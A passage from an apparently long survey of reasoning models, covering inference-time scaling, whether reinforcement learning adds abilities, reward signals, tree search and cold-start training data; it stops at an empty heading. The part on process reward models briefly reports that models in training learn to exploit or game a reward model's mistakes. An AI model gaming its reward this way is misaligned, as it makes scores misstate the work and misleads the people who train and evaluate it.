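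If computation got cheaper at Sutton's rate, that would explain only about a 1.6-fold fall in price over a year. Profit margins also affect prices, but most of the 390-fold fall probably came from better models and more efficient ways of running them. The o3 preview used expensive search to do what better models could soon do cheaply.

### When longer reasoning stops helping

More thinking can also lower accuracy. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which accuracy on mathematics and logic problems fell or fluctuated as the chain of thought grew longer. Researchers call it inverse scaling when more computation makes results worse, and overthinking when a model continues past the length that would have worked best.

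Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, because models write longer chains when problems are harder or when their reasoning has already gone wrong. Long chains would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if the length did no harm. R1's attempt at the round-table problem is clearer evidence of harm, because R1 found the right answer first and then abandoned it after further reasoning.

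Repeated revision can help one model and hurt another. If each round corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones, accuracy moves toward 67%, where the two effects balance. A model that starts at 50% therefore improves with more revision, while one that starts at 80% gets worse. The revision model that Snell and colleagues trained turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. They fixed this by using voting or a verifier to choose among all the versions instead of taking the last. The returns to long chains, like those to parallel samples, depend on recognizing a right answer.

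Laber and colleagues measured how reasoning models cope as problems get longer. They tested five models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by distillation, training smaller models on R1's outputs. The tasks were adding a list of numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each is simple, and the length $n$ ranged from 2 to 500. The chance of a right answer fell approximately as

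$$p(n) = p_\infty + (p_0 - p_\infty)\,e^{-n/\nu}$$

Here $p_0$ is the chance of a correct answer on a very short problem, $p_\infty$ is the chance on a very long one, which may come from guessing, and $\nu$ measures how long a problem the model can handle. For addition, $\nu$ was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest. If $p_0$ were 1 and $p_\infty$ were 0, the smallest model would add 100 numbers correctly about 2% of the time and the largest about 76%. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied $\nu$ by about 1.6, so increasing model size had diminishing returns.

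We would expect an exponential decline if a model had a small, constant chance of making a mistake on each item. With repeated sampling, the number of attempts needed would then grow exponentially with the number of items. If the curve for the largest model continued, the model would need about four attempts on average to add 500 numbers correctly, and nearly a million to add 5,000. An agent with a Python interpreter could do either sum at once, so this is a limit on unaided chains of thought that a better method can avoid.

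Larger models also used no fewer tokens on the problems they got right. In Hex, by contrast, better training reduced the amount of search needed. Each token takes more computation in a larger model, so the larger models' correct answers took more computation. But all five models were trained on R1's chains, so they may have reproduced R1's patterns, including the length of its output. Laber and colleagues note that they tested one family of models on four tasks, and that the models had different starting points.

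### Very long runs and many agents

Developers have kept increasing the time models spend on a problem. Noam Brown says that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and that systems in 2026 run for days or weeks. Going from ten seconds to a week is an increase of about 60,000-fold. But the models also improved at every stage, so the progression doesn't show how longer runs would have affected o1's performance.

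Results on ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of interactive puzzle games, show that long runs require more than extra tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, including the cycle double cover conjecture, but at first it did badly on these games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense its history when that grew too long. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official tests, but Sol solved all six levels with the new settings. These settings contain no knowledge of the puzzles, so they are a general way to use more computation, of the kind Sutton's argument allows.

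According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, in a $26,000 run with a setup that let it carry forward its own notes. Eleven weeks later, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%. Hardware does not get cheaper fast enough to explain this gain, and as with ARC-AGI-1, the model changed between the two results.

Noam Brown thinks teams of agents are the way to overcome the slowness of a single chain, and expects them to specialize and share what they learn. The pass@k formula wouldn't limit such a team, because it assumes independent attempts. But a team can divide up only the parts of a task that don't depend on each other, and Brown accepts that parallel methods generally use computation less efficiently. He also warns that tests for dangerous abilities usually spend less than $100 on inference, while a government could spend $10 million.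 The tests will miss a lot if returns continue over those five tenfold increases.

He argues that large budgets preview future models, and that an ability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. The cost of ARC-AGI-1 also fell, but by much less. Some answers are worth a very high price anyway, and his slides give the example of new life-saving drugs.

### Whether search keeps improving with computation

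In a January 2025 comment on the post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, the writer Gwern argued that search raises a score immediately "but asymptotes hard", after which a developer needs a smarter model to guide the search. If more search were enough, he wrote, computers would have solved chess in the 1960s. He considered Jones's work a better guide than that of Snell and colleagues. He objected that they kept their models fixed and looked at average problems, when the hardest ones are worth the most.

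The public evidence largely supports his view of fixed models. In Hex, performance followed an S-curve as search increased, for every network, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* notes that reasoning models' performance typically levels off as they think for longer. The main exception is repeated sampling with a perfect verifier. Coverage rose across four tenfold increases in samples, and the formula for mixed difficulty predicts the later gains. This meets the standard for continued growth, but few real tasks have a verifier that good, and voting stops improving results after about two tenfold increases.

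More importantly, Gwern argues that developers can use the results of search to improve the model itself. When o1 solves a problem after many dead ends, its developer can remove the dead ends and train the next model on what remains. The new model starts from a higher success rate, so it can achieve more with the same amount of search. AlphaZero improved through this cycle, and ARC Prize adds that customers may pay for the searches that supply the training data. Premise 2 is therefore much stronger for search and learning together than for search alone. Search alone has continued to improve mainly where a reliable verifier was available or better training had raised its limit.

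## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out existing ones

Training a model on the results of its own searches, as Gwern described, may give it new abilities or make it more likely to use abilities it gained in pretraining. If training only brings out existing abilities, then most of the learning that scaled with computation happened in pretraining, and reinforcement learning mainly reduces the search needed at inference. For example, a problem that the base model solves once in 100 attempts might take the trained model two attempts.

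### What base models solve in many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts per problem. If training adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails every time. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and trained versions that other researchers had released.

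On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained models did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, the trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, while its base model solved the same 19 and four others. Results were similar for programming and for problems with images.

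An example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 5% of attempts and another on 1%, and training raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average score with one attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 1,000 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, but the trained model can solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues saw something like this when they trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on problems it hadn't trained on:

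| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Over the last 300 steps, the single-attempt score rose by 3 points, but the score at 256 attempts fell by more than 4 points. The single-attempt score on the training problems rose by 16 points over the same steps, so the model was probably overfitting to a small set of problems. A larger set might have reduced the drop at 256 attempts.

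Group size, the number of attempts sampled per problem in training, may matter too. When Yue and colleagues raised it from 8 to 32, the trained model did slightly better with many attempts, though the base model still overtook it. The improvement fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that larger groups help with hard problems.

Distillation could give a small model abilities that its own reinforcement learning had not produced. A 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. The added abilities came from R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger.

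Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that a language model has too many possible outputs to explore at random, so it relies on pretraining to produce sensible attempts, and that this reliance also keeps it close to what it learned in pretraining. They leave open whether a model trained with much more reinforcement learning would surpass its base model.

### Getting the gains without training

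If the abilities are already in the base model, a better way of sampling might bring them out. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with a method called power sampling. It favors whole responses that the base model considers likely, by raising the probability of each response to a power, $\alpha$, and sampling in proportion to the result:

$$p_{\text{power}}(\mathbf{x}) \propto p(\mathbf{x})^{\alpha}$$

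Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, a standard setting that makes a model favor the most likely next token. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single solution, while another has a probability of 60% and leads to three solutions, each with an overall probability of 20%. The single solution is then the most likely response. With $\alpha$ set to 4, the value Karan and Du used, power sampling picks the first opening about 84% of the time. The equivalent low temperature picks it about 16% of the time, because the choice depends only on the probabilities of the openings.

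Calculating these probabilities for every possible response is impractical, so the program approximates them. It repeatedly picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and usually keeps the version to which the base model assigns a higher probability. This search needs no verifier. Karan and Du estimate that the method uses about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer.

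They compared it with GRPO training on three models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

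On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the gain from training, and just lowering the temperature recovered two-thirds of it. But the trained model was a modest example of reinforcement learning. Its responses averaged 671 tokens, only slightly more than the base model's 600, so it had not learned to write the long chains of thought that distinguish o1 and R1.

The result didn't hold on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the AIME. Training raised the smaller model's score on the 2024 exams from 10.0% to 23.1%, while power sampling left it about the same, at 9.6%. Power sampling also produced more responses that repeated themselves or never reached an answer, so a better sampler might recover more of the gain.

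Zhang and colleagues then ran the smaller base model and its trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. Wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. The remaining tokens, about 96% of the total, came from the base model. This combination scored 18.4%, against 10.0% for the base model and 19.3% for the trained one, so it recovered about 90% of the gain from training.

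The first replacement was always "Alright", the word that began the trained model's answers. Forcing the base model to start with this word, with no further help, raised its score to 13.2%, which accounted for about 35% of the gain. Most of the rest came from later choices. When the program used the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement, the score was only 14.7%.

This suggests a middle position. The base model could write nearly all of a good solution but often failed to make the few choices that led to one, and reinforcement learning taught it to make them. With 256 attempts, the combination also solved 67.5% of the problems, against 61.4% for the trained model. A higher single-attempt score therefore doesn't require the loss of variety that Yue and colleagues observed.

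### Random rewards and a single example

Some experiments improved a model with rewards that carried no information about which answers were right. Rewards decided by coin toss should not favor any kind of attempt over time. But when Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way in 2025, its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when correct answers were rewarded, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Because random rewards can't teach mathematics, most of the usual gain on this test may have come from something the model could already do.

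Data contamination (test problems appearing in the pretraining text) explains at least part of this. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME, and on a newly made benchmark only correct rewards gave stable gains.

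*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment. Random and deliberately incorrect rewards both improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B or made it worse. The paper adds that the prompt's format probably lowered the Qwen model's initial score, so some of the gain may have come from adapting to the test. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) suggests that the training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

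Contamination may not be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained another model, OLMo-2, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a math problem. The paper proposes that the instruction prompts useful behavior, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce. *Checking the Checkers* describes the question as open and gives two other proposed explanations, the limit on the size of each update and the strength of the starting model.

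Contamination also weakens some of the evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't add abilities. Yue and colleagues used mostly Qwen2.5 models, and a base model that has memorized an answer will produce it if it tries often enough. Their results on older mathematics problems may therefore exaggerate what the base models could work out. The programming problems are better evidence, because many date from August 2024 to January 2025 and were probably too recent for the models to have memorized.

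Correct rewards can work with very little data. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training on one problem could match training on thousands, and concluded that the ability was already "buried in the base model". That inference is reasonable, because one problem can't contain the mathematics needed for all the others. But the model attempts that problem again at every training step, so training on one example can still take a lot of computation.

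### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Yue and colleagues counted a mathematics problem as solved if the final answer was right. This test becomes less reliable as the number of attempts grows. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,024 times would have about a 64% chance of being right at least once.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was especially clear on the 2025 problems, which were too new to be in the pretraining data. The difference was much smaller on two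 easier sets, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which contains many physics problems.

They also explain how a reward for right answers can improve reasoning. Suppose that sound reasoning gives a right answer with probability $\alpha$ and flawed reasoning with a lower probability, $\beta$, and that a share $p_c$ of attempts are sound. For large groups, the average advantages in GRPO are

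$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 20% of the time, and 30% of attempts are sound, the averages are about +1.0 and −0.4. Training then makes sound reasoning more likely, although the verifier never checks it. The process is imperfect, because a flawed attempt that happens to reach the right answer also gets a positive advantage. In their own training run, many responses to easy problems still contained flawed reasoning after nearly all the final answers were right.

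Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses. They read the responses to the hardest AIME problems that the 7-billion-parameter models had solved, and found sound reasoning on five of six problems for the base model and four of six for the trained one. They also removed the problems that seemed easiest to guess, and the base model still overtook the trained one. But they read responses to only a handful of problems, too few to settle whether lucky guesses explain the base model's lead.

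Wen and colleagues covered many more responses, but used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning. The model checked each response several times, and the researchers read some of its judgments themselves. Since DeepSeek had trained the judge on the outputs of a newer version of R1, it may also have been more likely to accept reasoning in the trained model's style. Overall, their study is good evidence that scoring only final answers overstates what base models can do on hard mathematics. It doesn't explain the results in programming, where a model is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

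### Longer training

Another possibility is that most experiments stop too early. In May 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, which continued reinforcement learning for much longer. Wen and colleagues report that it produced new patterns of reasoning but lost some coverage when the model was allowed many attempts. Liu and colleagues speculated that earlier projects had used a single subject and ended before real exploration could begin. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) singles out the gains on puzzles made of letters arranged in two dimensions, where the starting model had performed poorly.

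Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, tested 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including a later version of ProRL. Each model and the starting model it was trained from made eight attempts at each mathematics and physics problem. Yang divided the gains into three parts: finishing before the token limit more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished all eight times but always got wrong. The third part, after subtracting the problems on which the reverse happened, added at most 2.1 points on any set of problems.

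Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts will still fail eight times in a row 43% of the time. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After more sampling and a reading of the answers, just five still fit that description. The models with more training steps did not solve noticeably more new problems. ProRL's later version did better on physics entirely because it finished more answers in time.

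Reinforcement learning saves computation at inference when it helps a model finish its answer within a token limit. Yang selected problems on which the trained models had an advantage with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the starting models scored 44%. With about 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%.

But these starting models could already write long chains of thought, and most had learned to do so by distillation from R1. Yang's results are therefore weak evidence of what reinforcement learning added to R1 itself. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the starting model. Applied directly to a partly pretrained model, it improved results with both 1 and 32 attempts. Applied after fine-tuning on example solutions, it only made the model more consistent.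 But 32 attempts may be too few to show the crossing that Yue and colleagues found.

### Problems the starting model never solved

The clearest evidence of a new ability comes from Sun and colleagues. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about building factories that sort robots, into a programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of problems, the program had to accept robots whose colored tape contained a particular sequence. A model with 4 billion parameters, already trained to follow instructions, solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each.

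Ordinary GRPO didn't help, because no attempt succeeded and the model had nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed. This soon stopped helping, but the model now occasionally solved a problem completely, though still less than 1% of the time. They then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate showed little progress for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, including on 100 problems kept out of training.

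The training seems to have done more than make an existing solution more likely. The model could presumably already write simple programs and follow rules, so the training may have taught it to combine familiar skills, which is also how people learn many new abilities. The training method mattered too, since more computation with ordinary GRPO would probably have achieved nothing. Partial credit, however, is a general technique that contains no advice on how to solve the puzzles.

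Yuan and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model individual operations and found that reinforcement learning could then teach it to combine them. But in mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found that models that had mastered two skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and rarely developed new strategies.

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities may depend on what the models practice. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of mathematics problems so that the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78% and 58%. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained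 on Countdown puzzles could solve larger ones and use arrangements of steps that hadn't appeared in training, though some arrangements remained difficult.

Some prior experience of combining skills may also be necessary. *Select and Improve* (2026) first trained models on examples and then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems. Models that had seen two-part examples improved substantially, while those that had seen only the individual skills didn't improve at all. The paper says this is in tension with the results of Yuan and colleagues. Both results could be explained if the models that had seen only individual skills almost never completed a chain, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to build on.

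### Whether a rare success counts as an ability

The main conclusion of Yue and colleagues depends on treating anything a base model can produce in about 1,000 attempts as something it can already do. They acknowledge that some limit is necessary, since random typing would eventually produce every correct solution. Similarly, it would be strange to conclude that AlphaGo Zero learned nothing because an untrained program playing random legal moves could, in principle, produce any of its games.

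A thousand attempts is far more realistic, but the attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. Someone without a verifier couldn't identify the correct answer, and voting wouldn't help because nearly all the answers would be wrong. If training makes the model right 80% of the time, that person can use the first answer.

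The trained model also has no answer key for a new problem. If it still succeeds more often than the base model, training must have taught it something general about which steps lead to right answers. That is learning by the definition used here, even if the base model could occasionally have taken the same steps by chance. In this sense, reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that it can do some of the verifier's work itself.

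Rare successes matter to someone with a reliable verifier and a large budget. A mathematician with a proof checker might prefer a base model that solves more problems in 1,000 attempts to a trained one that solves fewer problems more consistently. The range of problems the base model can solve also matters for forecasting. If reinforcement learning can only make existing successes more frequent, its gains will run out once the model reliably solves everything in that range, unless developers improve the pretraining.

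Premise 1, that the gains come from search or learning, is true in its strongest form if reinforcement learning adds abilities, because the models would then be discovering them through their own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did. If reinforcement learning mainly brings out existing abilities, the premise still holds, because pretraining is also learning and reinforcement learning trains the model to produce directly what once took a long search. But more of the gains would then come from pretraining, and therefore from the human-written text it used.

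The premise fails only for gains that involve neither search nor learning. A better prompt format involves neither, and small changes of this kind can matter, since forcing a model to begin with "Alright" improved its results. Memorized answers do come from learning, but they aren't evidence of reasoning. Formatting and memorization probably explain much of the improvement in some experiments with Qwen2.5 on older benchmarks, but they can't explain how Sun and colleagues' model learned to solve puzzles in a new language.

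The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable at tasks they could already do occasionally, and that it can add abilities when the training tasks and rewards build up to them gradually. Most of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained with far less computation than leading companies use. The newest models have solved open problems in mathematics, whose solutions they can't have memorized. Outside researchers can't test whether the base models could have produced the same proofs in a few thousand attempts, because the companies haven't released those base models.

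## Human knowledge in the training recipe

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a base model's existing abilities more reliable, the human-written text behind those abilities may account for much of the gains. That would weaken the case for premise 3, that the gains do not depend on built-in human knowledge of how to reason. Since 2023, developers have dropped several ways of guiding a model's reasoning by hand, but they still choose the text it learns from, the problems it practices on and, in many cases, examples of good reasoning.

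### Grading each step

In 2023, OpenAI had people grade a model's mathematics line by line. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, each marking a step as positive, negative or neutral. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. A solution's score is the product of these probabilities:

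$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%. If the model lowers one of them to 10%, the score falls to 8%.

Lightman and colleagues compared the process reward model with one that had learned only from whether final answers were right. On 234 recent exam questions in mathematics and science, with 100 sampled solutions to choose from for each, the process reward model picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other reward model and 61.3% for majority voting. On competition mathematics, the process reward model's lead grew as the number of samples increased. This is some evidence against Sutton's expectation that human knowledge will matter less as computation grows. But the researchers used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, and chose not to use them to train the model that wrote those solutions.

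DeepSeek tried using process reward models in training while developing R1, but gave up. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or tell whether an intermediate step is right. Models may label the steps poorly, and human labeling doesn't scale. The model in training also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and retraining the reward model takes more computation. DeepSeek still found the method good for ranking finished answers, probably because choosing among 100 solutions exposes only a few of the reward model's mistakes, while rewarding high scores over millions of training attempts exposes many more.

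*Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI in the same week as R1, describes a similar choice. Moonshot did without process reward models, which judge individual reasoning steps, and without value functions and tree search. But it built a warm-up set of examples to teach planning, evaluation, reflection and exploration, so its recipe still contained a human idea of what good reasoning looks like. It also selected the problems carefully and raised their difficulty over time.

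Some researchers want to bring back feedback on intermediate steps. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) argues that rewarding only the outcome makes training slow and unstable, because a chain of reasoning can run to thousands of tokens and its first mistake can be anywhere. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) accepts that models can game a process reward model, and has a program check each step instead. The program relies on the expected inputs and outputs declared for every permitted operation, so people don't need to label steps. They still have to define the operations, which may restrict the model to methods its designers foresaw.

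### Tree search

DeepSeek also tried to copy the cycle that had worked for AlphaGo Zero. It prompted the model to divide its answers into marked steps, used Monte Carlo tree search to find solutions, and then used the results to train both the model and a value model that estimated how promising each partial solution was.

The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. DeepSeek limited how far the search could expand each point, but the search then sometimes got stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and because it guided every step, its errors misdirected the search. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that tree search can improve answers at inference if a good value model already exists, but that getting a model to improve repeatedly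 through its own tree search remains a significant challenge.

Dropping tree search doesn't clearly support premise 3, because tree search contains no knowledge of mathematics and search is one of Sutton's two methods. DeepSeek removed a human decision about how to organize the search. Any searching R1 does happens within the chain of thought, in whatever way reinforcement learning rewarded.

Tree search has lasted longer in formal mathematics, where people write proofs in a language such as Lean and a program checks every step. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind (2024) built for Lean, worked with a separate geometry program to solve four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The researchers used a language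 model to turn about a million problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. For the hardest problems, it also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve. This raised the share of problems solved by 15 percentage points over extensive tree search alone.

DeepSeek itself used tree search for proofs in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren et al., 2025) combined it with reinforcement learning, and several of the researchers also worked on R1. Lean removes the two difficulties DeepSeek had with process rewards, because it defines what a step is and checks whether the step is valid. DeepSeek's failure with tree search in R1 is therefore evidence about tree search in ordinary language, and only weak evidence about tree search where software can check every step.

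A year after AlphaProof's silver medal, general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language instead of Lean. A general method had overtaken a specialized one, as Sutton would predict. But the newer models differed in many other ways, and dropping Lean did not remove all the human design. Google DeepMind had given its model a collection of good solutions and some general tips on approaching Olympiad problems.

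### Strategies for programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a strategy that engineers designed with one that a model learned. The engineers designed theirs for o1-ioi, the version of o1 that OpenAI entered in the 2024 informatics olympiad. They split each problem into the parts that earn separate marks, sampled 10,000 programs for each part, and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on test inputs written by the model. They ranked the groups with a formula that combined a learned scoring function, the test results, and penalties tuned on earlier contests. The system then submitted programs in rotation, starting with the hardest parts.

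With this strategy, o1-ioi scored 213 points. Fifty submissions chosen at random would have averaged 156, so the engineering added 57 points. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. This run used a much simpler procedure. OpenAI gave o3 each problem whole, sampled 1,024 programs and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation.

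Ratings on Codeforces, a programming contest website, followed the same pattern. Extra training on code raised o1's rating from 1,673 to 1,807, and the full strategy raised it further to 2,214. Most of the second increase came from rejecting programs that failed the public tests, which alone brought the rating to 2,092. o3 reached 2,724 without the engineered strategy.

Part of what o3 learned resembled what the engineers had built. When a solution was hard to check, it often wrote a second, slow but simple program and compared the outputs. OpenAI attributes this to reinforcement learning. But human contestants check their work the same way, and o3's pretraining data may have described the method. If so, reinforcement learning selected an existing human technique, though nobody had to program it in.

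OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with the old strategy. It also trained o3 with more computation and newer data. The comparison therefore shows that a better-trained model could win gold without the engineering, but the engineering might still have added points.

Human-designed strategies continued to help other models. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) brought gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model, to gold level at the 2025 IOI. They grouped programs by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted in rotation, much as o1-ioi had. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) uses specially selected problems, synthetic examples of reasoning, and a designed loop that repeatedly generates and refines programs. These strategies contain human ideas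 about contests, but they are also ways to use thousands of samples, so Sutton could reasonably accept part of them as general methods for using computation.

### Habits that a model needs before training

A recipe can omit all instructions on how to reason and still depend on habits the base model learned from human text. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They gave two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical reinforcement learning on Countdown for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

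Qwen already tended to check its work and abandon failing approaches, while Llama rarely did either. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, but Llama's never changed this way.

Before repeating the reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits. After training on examples that included backtracking, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as those with right ones. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. Llama's improvement therefore came from learning a way of working through a problem, not from correct solutions or extra tokens alone.

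This is probably the best evidence against premise 3. Gandhi and colleagues picked the habits because human experts use them, so they were building in something very close to human knowledge of how to reason. But reinforcement learning then selected among the habits. After Llama saw examples of all four, the training strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

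Ordinary text can also supply the habits, but backtracking and checking were uncommon in a sample of 200,000 documents from two mathematics collections. The researchers made two training sets from such documents, one rich in the habits and one with very few, and had a model rewrite both in the same format. After further pretraining on the rich set, Llama improved about as much as Qwen under reinforcement learning, but it improved little after pretraining on the other set. Each set had 8.3 million tokens, less than a millionth of the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, so a developer could easily include or omit that much useful text without noticing.

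However, the experiment used only one game and four attempts per problem, so a run with many more attempts might have found and reinforced the rare cases in which Llama backtracked successfully. A larger base model might also have needed less help. Llama-3.1-70B showed most of the habits more often than the small Llama, though it still seldom backtracked. Nobody has shown whether the gap between the two 3-billion-parameter models would close with a hundred times more reinforcement learning.

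### Cold-start examples

Many developers train a model on examples of reasoning, called cold-start data, before reinforcement learning begins. DeepSeek did this for R1 but not for R1-Zero. It sampled chains of thought from R1-Zero and kept those that were readable and reached correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a more natural, conversational style, a language model followed those examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to make the reasoning pleasant to read. It warns that R1's lively style reflects its engineers' choices and is not a sign of humanlike intelligence.

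*DeepSeek-R1* reports scores at each stage of training:

| | R1-Zero | R1 after cold-start examples | R1 after first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| Graduate-level science | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |
| Following instructions | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

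The base model had started at 15.6% on the AIME, so a few thousand examples gave it about 70% of the improvement that R1-Zero got from a full run of reinforcement learning. By the end, though, R1 was only two points ahead of R1-Zero on the AIME, and it was behind on the Chinese olympiad and on science. In mathematics, the examples helped early but made little difference later, which is the pattern Sutton describes for human knowledge.

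Programming doesn't fit the pattern so well, since R1 scored 16 points higher. The cold-start examples may have helped, but so may the much larger set of training examples that DeepSeek added later. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly lowered performance. A true test would give two copies of the base model equal amounts of reinforcement learning, but give only one of them the cold-start examples.

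### Learning from a stronger model's reasoning

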